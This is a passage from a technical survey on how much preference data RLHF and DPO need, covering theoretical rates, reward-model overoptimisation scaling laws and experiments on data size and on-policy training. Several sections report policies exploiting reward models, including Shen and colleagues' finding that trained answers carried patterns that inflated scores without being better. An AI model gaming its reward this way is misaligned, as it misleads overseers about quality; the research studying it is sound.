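Fitting a policy can take more data than fitting a reward model, even if both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues show this with responses of two tokens. The first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of its d features, and the second token adds a simple term whose weight is already known. Fitting a reward model therefore only requires estimating the k weights that matter. The policy's probability for the first token also depends on the second token's likely reward, which involves all d features in their construction.

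A reward model that searches for the best k features has a mean squared error of order (k log d)/n in reward differences over the compared pairs. For DPO's implicit reward, no estimator can achieve an error below order d/n. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the reward model needs about 1/49 as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

Real rewards may not be that sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. At those levels, the advantage is only a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9. Searching over all sets of k features is also impractical for large d. A faster method has an error bound of √(k · log d/n). But the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is above roughly d², or 17 million here, and at that size the faster method's bound is larger than d/n. So the theorem doesn't prove that the faster method has an advantage.

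In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer. That fits the theory, although the experiment did not measure sparsity.

### Learning without a reward function

One way to handle cyclic preferences is to drop the reward function. The learner estimates the probability that each response beats every other response, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if the learner may randomise. In the three-person cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

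Good coverage of this policy is then not enough. The proof, from the paper that introduced chi-squared preference optimisation, uses one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives responses a and b with probability 1/2 each and never gives c or d.

| Pair | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| any two of a, b and c | tie | tie |
| a and d | tie | d always wins |
| b and d | d always wins | tie |
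| c and d | c always wins | d always wins |

No policy beats always giving a in problem 1 or always giving b in problem 2. Both of these policies have a coverage coefficient of 2, but the data contain only ties between a and b, so the data look the same in both problems. A learner that gives a loses every time to d in problem 2, and one that gives b loses every time to d in problem 1. The best compromise gives b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. In either problem, some other policy beats it 62.5% of the time.

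Suppose two good responses, a and b, tie, and a third response, d, never appears in the data. If a reward function determines preferences, a and b have equal rewards, so d must do equally well against both. Without a reward function, d can beat one and tie with the other. The same paper recovers an n^(−1/2) rate under the much stronger requirement that the data cover the target policy paired with every possible rival.

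A less drastic option is to keep a ranking of the items but drop the scores. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which the higher-ranked item wins every comparison with the same probability, such as 75%. This model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In the hub design, people compare 100 items only with a single hub item. If each of the 100 beats the hub 75% of the time, a Bradley-Terry learner concludes that they are equally good. Under the ranking model, the 100 items could be in any order, and the top one would beat each of the others 75% of the time. The learner could not identify the top item from any number of comparisons with the hub.

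The theorem bounds the mean squared error in the win probabilities over all pairs of m items. If α is the size of the largest group of items that people never compare with each other, the worst-case error is at least

α(α − 1)/(4m²),

even with unlimited comparisons of the chosen pairs. For the hub design with 101 items, this is 0.243. Guessing 50% for every pair gives an error of at most 0.25, so in the worst case the data are almost worthless. The chain design also has an error that stays above a constant.

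Randomly assigning items to positions in the design helps in some cases. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the expected error is then at most on the order of the average of 1/√k_i, where k_i is the number of other items that people compare with item i. The hub and chain designs still fail, since most of their items have only one or two opponents. But if people compare all pairs within each half of the items and none across the halves, the error falls as 1/√m. A Bradley-Terry learner could never relate the two halves, but under random assignment an item's win rate in its own half also indicates its place in the full ranking.

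### Biased ratings

Numeric ratings would avoid cycles, but people may use the scale unevenly. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the average rating rises with the true reward but not in proportion to it. In the paper's example, a response with reward r gets an average rating of r².

If the average rating is the square of the reward, the best response still has the highest average rating, but small differences near the bottom of the scale become much harder to detect. Rewards of 0.1 and 0, for example, become ratings of 0.01 and 0. If the noise in each rating has a constant size, n ratings are enough to detect rating differences of about n^(−1/2), which correspond to reward differences of about n^(−1/4) near the bottom of the scale. Halving the performance gap then takes 16 times as much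 data instead of four times as much.

Ji and colleagues prove this slow rate for LCB, a standard pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a penalty from each response's average rating. Bias alone doesn't explain the result, because in their example the noise also shrinks as the reward falls. LCB's penalty doesn't account for this and reduces all low ratings to zero, which removes the differences between them. With even coverage, picking the response with the highest average rating would keep the n^(−1/2) rate. Their other negative result is for uneven coverage, where a rarely rated response can look best by chance if extreme ratings are more common than LCB's penalty allows for. The gap can then stay above a constant.

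Comparisons have the usual n^(−1/2) rate if they follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. But that assumes people are biased when they rate responses and unbiased when they compare them. If the same distortion affects comparisons, a reward difference of 0.1 near the bottom of the scale gives the better response a 50.25% chance of winning instead of 52.5%, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Ji and colleagues prove that, with this shared distortion and two responses, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons if the variance of the rating noise is at most 4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theoretical case for comparisons therefore depends on evidence that people are less biased when they compare than when they rate.

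### Private labels

Noise is easier to handle when we know exactly how it arose. In local label privacy, each labeller's device randomly flips some answers before sending them. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies the standard scheme, which keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A smaller ε means more privacy.

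Flipping pulls every win probability towards 50%. It multiplies the distance from 50% by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so n private labels are worth about

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

ordinary ones.

| Privacy level ε | Share of labels flipped | Data needed, relative to no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 times |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times |

When the preference model is wrong, the exponent on the sample size n doesn't change. Wu and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for the regularised gap under single-policy coverage, and a lower bound that depends on n and ε in the same way for ε up to 1. For the ordinary performance gap, they cite earlier work with a rate of n^(−1/2) and the same effective sample size.

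These rates hold only if the learner includes the flipping in its likelihood. A learner that ignores the flipping fits the wrong preference model. At ε = 1, a true reward difference of 1 produces a win rate of 61% instead of 73%, and the uncorrected fit gives an estimate of 0.43 for that difference. With two responses, the greedy choice would still be right, but the regularised policy would never reach its target.

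Wu and colleagues tested their method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 38,821 comparisons of assistant responses. The win rate was 53.8% before preference training. With private labels, it was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. By the formula, the private datasets were equivalent to about 97, 2,300 and 22,500 ordinary comparisons, so the lack of improvement at ε = 0.1 is unsurprising. DPO without privacy reached 70.4%, but Wu and colleagues didn't report a non-private run of their own method, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from privacy.

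## What do experiments show as preference data grow?

The theorems bound how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. With a language model, nobody knows the best possible reward, so experimenters usually measure the gain instead, which is the trained model's average reward minus the reference policy's. They also need to score a very large number of responses, and human judges are too expensive for that.

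### Optimising against a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

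One way to optimise is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is K = log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.6 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The other way is reinforcement learning. The gold reward followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: gain = α√K − βK
- reinforcement learning: gain = √K · (α − β log √K)

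Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain first rises roughly like √K and then falls, which is overoptimisation. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-N peaks at K = 6.25, or N of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is back to zero by K = 25. Halving β would double the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to N = 60,000.

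They attribute the two constants to different errors in the proxy. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly mean choosing those whose noise happened to be high. That would lower α, but the true reward would never fall as the proxy reward rose. The fall probably comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, which is a failure of coverage in the theory's sense. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may also give high scores to answers that are far too long.

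In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it had an effect like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in K. A quadratic in √K fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

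Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 12 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. But α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size, and the researchers offered no formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data did much better, so the benefit came from new information rather than longer training.

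*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula for a reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. For n training comparisons, the formula is a constant plus 0.015 · log n, plus a similar term for model size. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as many comparisons add about 3.5 percentage points. The formula fit a dataset about helpfulness, but a dataset of summaries gave very different curves. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a small performance gap.

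### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing formula. The best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log n, K),

where n is the number of comparisons and K is now a cap on the policy's divergence from the reference policy. They derived it from a simple selection problem and then tested it with a gold model.

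In the selection problem there is a large set of possible responses. Each has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, every reward is a standard normal variable. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, independently of the others. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is zero. The learner sees n comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come, and then picks a suitable response. Aouad and colleagues prove that

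gain ≤ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The limit from K uses an inequality that relates averages under two distributions P and Q. For any function f,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe the learner's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f be t times the reward of the chosen response, for some t > 0. Under Q that reward is a standard normal variable, so the last term is at most t²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2K) minimizes the right side and gives gain ≤ √(2K). This limit holds for any amount of data, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy can't concentrate on the best responses, even if they are known.

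The limit from n starts by counting. There are at most 2n different responses in n comparisons. The data contain no information about any other response, so each of those has an expected reward of zero. The learner therefore can't do better than to know the exact rewards of all the compared responses and pick the best suitable one. On average at most 2pn of them are suitable. Let Z be the highest reward among these, or zero if they are all negative. The average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the averages for each suitable response, which is at most (1 + 2pn) · e^(t²/2). Since e^(t · average of Z) can't exceed the average of e^(tZ), taking logarithms gives

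average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + t/2,

and the best t gives √(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

If 1% of responses suit any given prompt, this limit is 2.9 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 takes about 33 times as much data, and raising it from 4 to 5 takes a further 90-fold increase.

For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2n) responses and compare every pair once. Without label noise, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of those responses, and the learner picks the highest-ranked suitable response, or the best of a random subset if K is small. The gain is close to √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2n))}) when K and p√(2n) are both large. The square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. With Bradley-Terry labels, the learner ranks responses by the share of comparisons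 they won, and the loss from ranking mistakes vanishes as n grows.

The law implies that K should grow like log(pn). Increasing K up to that level makes fuller use of the data, but increasing it further gains nothing. For best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − 1, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify about a hundred times as many candidates.

The model explains why the gain stops rising but not why it falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the data. The policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so loosening the cap on K can't lower the expected true reward. The fall in Gao's curves must come from proxies that aren't ideal.

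### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They paired the responses, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They then varied the number of comparisons, n, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each.

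They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, without training a policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. As an alternative to best-of-N, they reweighted the same responses by e^(η × proxy reward), the formula for the best regularised policy.

They fitted a + b · f(n) to ten proxies in each setting. The table gives R² for some of the settings.

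| Proxy and labels | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noise-free, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noise-free, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The R² of the √log n curve was between 97% and 99% in every setting with noise-free labels, and between 95% and 96% with Bradley-Terry labels, which differed from the noise-free ones in a third of cases. The curve fit clearly better than √n and n. In the noise-free tests, it also fit better than log n for the two larger proxies, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest. That isn't surprising, because between n = 600 and n = 300,000 a √log n curve differs from a straight line in log n by at most about 4% of its total rise.

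All three rival curves grow without limit. Aouad and colleagues didn't test a − b/√n, the curve that the linear theory suggests, which levels off. If ten points lay exactly on a √log n curve, spaced evenly in √log n as in their main experiment, a − b/√n would fit them with an R² of about 0.89. So it would probably have fit the results of that experiment worse than √log n did. But a − b · n^(−1/4), which also levels off, would fit the same ten points with an R² of about 0.97. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain keeps growing or slowly approaches a ceiling.

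The shape also depends on rewards being normally distributed. The gain would level off if rewards had an upper limit, and it could grow faster than √log n if very high rewards were more common than under a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This suggests that the gain may eventually grow more slowly than the law predicts.

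### Why the two rates look so different

Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons cuts a gap of order n^(−1/2) tenfold but raises √log n by only about a quarter, from 2.83 to 3.55. The n^(−1/2) rate describes the distance to a fixed best policy, while √log n describes the gain over the reference policy. The next table puts both on the same scale. Its first column of gains assumes a best possible gain of 4 and a gap of 1 at n = 3,000.

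| Comparisons | Gain if the gap shrinks like n^(−1/2) | Gain if it grows like √log n |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 300,000 | 3.90 | 3.77 |
| 30 million | 3.99 | 4.40 |
| 3 billion | 4.00 | 4.95 |

The two theories predict similar gains up to 300,000 comparisons. Their predictions differ after that because they make different assumptions about what remains to be learned. In the linear theory, d weights determine every reward, so comparisons also provide information about untested responses, and little is left to gain once the learner knows the weights well. In the selection problem, the learner knows nothing about a response until someone compares it, and some untested responses are always better than the best one found so far, so there is no fixed best policy to approach. Describing this problem in linear terms gives every response its own feature, which makes d the number of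 possible responses. If d is far larger than n, the √(d/n) bound is uninformative.

Language models probably fall between these extremes. A reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones, as the proxies in the experiment did on 128 prompts outside their training data. But nobody has shown that a fixed, moderate number of weights describes all the qualities people care about.

### More comparisons, more prompts or more samples

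In the theorems, n is the number of independent comparisons. Real datasets can grow by adding new prompts, more pairs on the same prompts, or more sampled responses from which developers choose a pair. These additions don't provide the same amount of information.

A formula from survey sampling shows why new prompts matter. If each prompt has m comparisons, and the errors they cause have a correlation of ρ within a prompt, then n comparisons are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 prompts, 300 comparisons each and ρ = 0.1 (an illustrative value), 300,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 9,700. More comparisons on the same prompts could never raise this above 10,000, but twice as many prompts with 300 comparisons each would double it.

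*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published recipe for training assistants, reports that DPO improved as the number of different prompts grew. Adding more pairs per prompt while keeping the number of prompts at 64,000 brought no significant improvement, and scores on three tests fell slightly.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found the same for reward models in mathematics. The study used 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question. For the same total amount of data, more questions always gave a better reward model. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so this evidence applies only indirectly to human preferences.

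*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) sampled more responses to create more DPO training pairs. The model satisfied 80.6% of the constraints in an instruction-following test after training on 5,000 pairs, 80.9% after 15,000 and 80.3% after 20,000. If the performance gap shrinks like n^(−1/2), four times as much data should halve it, so either the gap was already small or the new pairs contained little new information.

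In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept one pair per prompt and increased the number of samples from 5 to 200. A common method scores the samples with a reward model and trains a model with DPO on the best and worst. As the number of samples grew, this method's results fluctuated or got worse on all four models they tested.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. With 200 samples, the worst response is so bad that the model can tell the two apart without learning anything useful about good answers. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the average with a rejected one about two below gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points better than the usual method. The win rate was only 34.6% when the two responses were one and two standard deviations above the average.

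Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest taking the best of all the samples but the worst of only five. With this method, performance improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for a sample two standard deviations below the average reward, but if rewards are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below. Its exact position may matter less than avoiding the extremes.

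Prompts for reinforcement learning have no human labels, so adding more can reduce the error from a limited set of prompts but not the error in the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The proxy reward kept rising, but scores on reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Increasing the number of responses sampled per prompt during training helped mainly from one to four.

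Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answers above reference answers that should have been hard to beat. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated their scores. They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and began training with coding and mathematics, where the reward is harder to exploit. This worked better than training on the original prompts alone. If the reward model is what limits performance, more prompts give the policy more opportunities to exploit it.

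### When more comparisons make results worse

Practical methods sometimes get worse with more comparisons, even though a minimax bound never rises with the number of comparisons n, because a learner can always ignore extra data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, shows that more preference data doesn't always improve DPO. The preferred responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs didn't help or lowered the scores. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point. The developers therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

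Because they trained for a single pass over the data, more pairs also meant more training steps. The decline may therefore be the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw, caused by the extra steps rather than the extra data. *Olmo 3* offers a similar explanation and compares the effect to the need for early stopping. The pairs themselves may also be a cause. Training on them makes the model resemble the larger model, whose responses were often much longer, and not every difference between the two models makes an answer better.

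The kind of pair mattered at least as much as the number of pairs. In one comparison, the average score over nine tests was 51.9 before preference training and 55.4 after DPO on pairs whose responses mostly came from strong models. Including worse rejected responses raised the average to 57.4, and adding the pairs from the large and small models raised it to 60.4.

With more data, reward models can also seem to get worse, depending on who judges them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using votes to decide which answer was preferred. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data. On questions with a known correct answer, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't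 reduce the loss at any model size.

They then used the 72-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 256 responses. The chosen responses scored highest on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs, but on Arena Hard, another automated test, they kept improving until 10 million. As training went on, the reward model began to score shorter answers higher. Arena Hard's instructions call for concise answers, while AlpacaEval's scores rose with length unless the researchers corrected for it. The amount of preference data needed for the best results therefore seems to depend on the judge.

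The source of the data matters too. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on a standard reward-model test after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 after training on the same number from Reddit, and 69.0 after training on the same number from Quora. A rate that depends only on n can't explain these differences.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes the true reward measurable, but learning from it differs from learning from people. The preferences it generates never form cycles or change from day to day, and there are no groups of labellers who disagree. Gao and colleagues point out that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the one between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to make similar mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, optimisation can exploit it without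 lowering the gold reward.

Noise-free labels also depart from the theory. The n^(−1/2) lower bound relies on comparisons between nearly equal responses being close to coin flips. If the better response always wins, a single comparison shows which of two responses is better, and the argument for the bound no longer applies. Among the gold-model experiments described here, only the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues follow the Bradley-Terry model.

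### Has anyone tested the n^(−1/2) rate on a language model?

Direct tests of how fast the gap shrinks appear to use only small artificial problems, such as the simulations by Li and colleagues. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also measures the gap to a known best policy, for DPO on simulated Bradley-Terry comparisons, but its aim is to choose better pairs. With the same number of comparisons, n, its method had a gap 58% to 61% smaller than one rival method. To match that, the rival would need about six times as many comparisons if the gap shrinks like n^(−1/2), or about two and a half times as many if it shrinks like 1/n.

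A test on a language model would need a fixed best policy. For example, the policy could choose only from a fixed pool of responses to each prompt, so that the gold model can identify the best one. The 8,192 responses per prompt that Aouad and colleagues collected would be enough. The proxy would also have to be able to represent the gold reward, which could be a linear function of the proxy's frozen features. Otherwise the curve would flatten for reasons unrelated to the rate. The labels would need Bradley-Terry noise, and each comparison should use a new prompt so that n counts independent observations.

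## Why does fresh data collected during training do better?

Most of the rates so far assume that all the comparisons exist before training starts. Developers can also have the model generate new responses as it trains, and have people or another model label them. Researchers call this data on-policy because it comes from the current policy. On-policy data often produces better models than a fixed dataset.

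### Fixed and fresh data compared

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports an early test of running DPO in rounds, with new labels each round. This iterative version earned more reward at the same KL divergence than DPO on a fixed dataset, even though the fixed dataset was larger than the one used in the first round.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates the training responses receives the latest weights. Offline DPO never updates that model, while online DPO updates it after every training step. All versions started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, they used 1,000 user prompts, and one reward model picked the best and worst responses to form each pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval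 2 and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | Chat, GPT-4 as judge | Chat, GPT-4o as judge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Updating the generator every 10 steps worked about as well as updating it every step. Online training beat offline DPO by 23 to 30 points in chat but only five in mathematics. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer during the online chat runs. Part of the chat gain may therefore come from preferences that the reward model and the judges have in common, although the win rates correct for length.

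Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal numbers of labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels, including Bradley-Terry noise. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000.

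Fresh data alone doesn't explain that tenfold saving. The method also samples sixteen responses per prompt and requests a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagrees most, and it changes the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. A simpler method in the same study, periodic RLHF, better isolates the effect of fresh labels. After every 25,600 labels, it retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the labels so far, then uses the new policy to generate the next responses. It otherwise follows the offline recipe, yet it did much better than offline RLHF.

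Asghari and colleagues also project that their best method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. This projection extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested.

Fresh data doesn't always win. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on the responses in UltraFeedback or on each model's own responses. The same preference model labelled both kinds of data. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

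| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| The model's own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

Zephyr did better with its own responses than with UltraFeedback's only after a first round of training on UltraFeedback. A second round raised its win rate to 33.3% with its own responses and to 23.8% with UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse responses early on and high-quality ones later. Coverage could also explain the result, because UltraFeedback includes responses from much stronger models and so probably represents good answers better than a weak model's own samples do.

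### How one round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the paper by Kim, Yun and colleagues that also proved the offline lower bound on distance to a target policy, explains how on-policy training can improve its own coverage. It studies policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩).

Setting θ = 0 gives the reference policy, and some θ* gives the target, the best regularised policy. On-policy DPO repeats three steps.

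1. Sample n pairs of responses from the current policy and get a label for each pair.
2. Fit a new policy with DPO on this batch alone, keeping the original reference policy in the DPO formula.
3. Use the new policy to generate the next batch.

Let ρ_k be the distance between θ and θ* after k rounds. Let C(ρ) be the worst coverage coefficient for the target among all policies within distance ρ of it. This coefficient is 1 when ρ = 0 and never exceeds e^(2ρ). With high probability, one round gives

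ρ_{k+1}² ≤ A · C(ρ_k) / n,

where A depends on the dimension, the scale of the rewards and logarithmic factors. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance again.

Suppose ρ₀ = 5, C(ρ) = e^(2ρ) and n = 5,000A. The table compares the resulting bounds with the bounds for the same total number of labels on responses from the reference policy.

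| Round | Coverage coefficient at the start of the round | Distance bound, on-policy | Distance bound, reference policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

The first batch must be large enough to start this process. With n = 500A, the bound after one round would be 6.6, larger than the starting distance of 5. The minimum batch size is proportional to C(ρ₀), so a poor reference policy requires a large first batch. Kim and colleagues assume that √C(ρ) is a convex function of ρ, which ensures that progress doesn't stall partway.

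Later batches can be smaller than the first. In the example, halving the distance takes about 3,500A labels starting from a distance of 5, but only 95A from 2.5 and 31A from 1.25. The number then rises again, reaching 77A at a distance of 0.31, because label noise matters more as the policy gets closer to the target. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting most labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

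The constants are too large for practical forecasts. With ten features and ρ₀ = η = 5, A is above 7 million even without its logarithmic factor. The theorem also assumes that the target belongs to the policy class and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### When is the number of comparisons logarithmic?

With ε as the distance from θ*, and C short for C(ρ₀), the paper's headline comparison is C · log(1/ε) labels for on-policy DPO against C/ε² for any offline learner that uses the reference policy's responses. The full theorem has another term. If η is about ρ₀, which keeps the rewards bounded, on-policy DPO needs about

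max{ρ₀²/ε², C · log(ρ₀/ε)}

labels, ignoring other constants and logarithms. For ρ₀ = 5 and C = 22,000, the counts are:

| Distance ε | Offline: C/ε² | Coverage term: C · log(ρ₀/ε) | Noise term: ρ₀²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 86,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 137,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 188,000 | 25 million |

The number of labels on-policy DPO needs is the larger of the last two numbers in each row, so the logarithmic count holds only while ε is above roughly ρ₀/√C, or 0.03 here. Below that, the number of labels grows like 1/ε² even with on-policy data.

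No learner with noisy labels can avoid the 1/ε² term. Moving θ by ε changes reward differences by about ε/η. By the earlier two-response argument, detecting that change takes on the order of η²/ε² labels, no matter which policy generated the responses.

For small ε, the advantage of on-policy data is thus a constant factor of about C/ρ₀², or 880 in the example, mainly because on-policy training removes the coverage coefficient from the rate. This factor is large when coverage is poor, but the exponent on n stays the same. The regularised gap is at most ε²/η, so it shrinks like 1/n, as it can with offline data.

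The noise term changes if the labeller reports exact reward differences instead of choices. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy training can then reduce a linear measure of error at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a minimum set by the reward model's own error.

### Choosing half of the comparisons in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid method that takes only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the learner computes before training. This distribution is an optimal design, a choice of samples that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible.

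The learner builds the design in two stages. For each prompt, it first finds the mix of responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response's reward relative to the average. It then chooses how often to use each prompt so that the data cover all the feature directions.

In the earlier example, the reference policy produces one common response 99% of the time and 100 rare ones the remaining 1%. Only one pair in 10,000 sampled from it contains two rare responses. The design would use all 101 responses equally often, so 98% of its pairs would contain two rare ones.

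After the first round, the design data limit the error on every response, which guarantees that the new policy covers the target well. In the second round, labels on that policy's responses reduce the error where the target puts its probability. If ε is the error in reward differences, scaled by η, over the target's responses, then for small ε the method needs about dρ₀²/ε² labels, with no coverage coefficient.

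So the advantage of fresh data in this setting comes largely from which responses people compare. A set of responses chosen in advance can give much of the same advantage if it covers the features well. But computing the design requires searching all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model, and the paper's experiments don't test the method.

### The cost of a poor starting point

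On-policy DPO avoids multiplying C by 1/ε², but it still needs about C labels to get started. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can't avoid such a cost in general. Their example has one prompt and two responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. With one new comparison per round, there is a constant probability that the regularised gap stays above 1/8 for the first

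½ · exp(η/8)

rounds. At η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds. The learner labels only what its policy happens to produce, so it may never see the better response.

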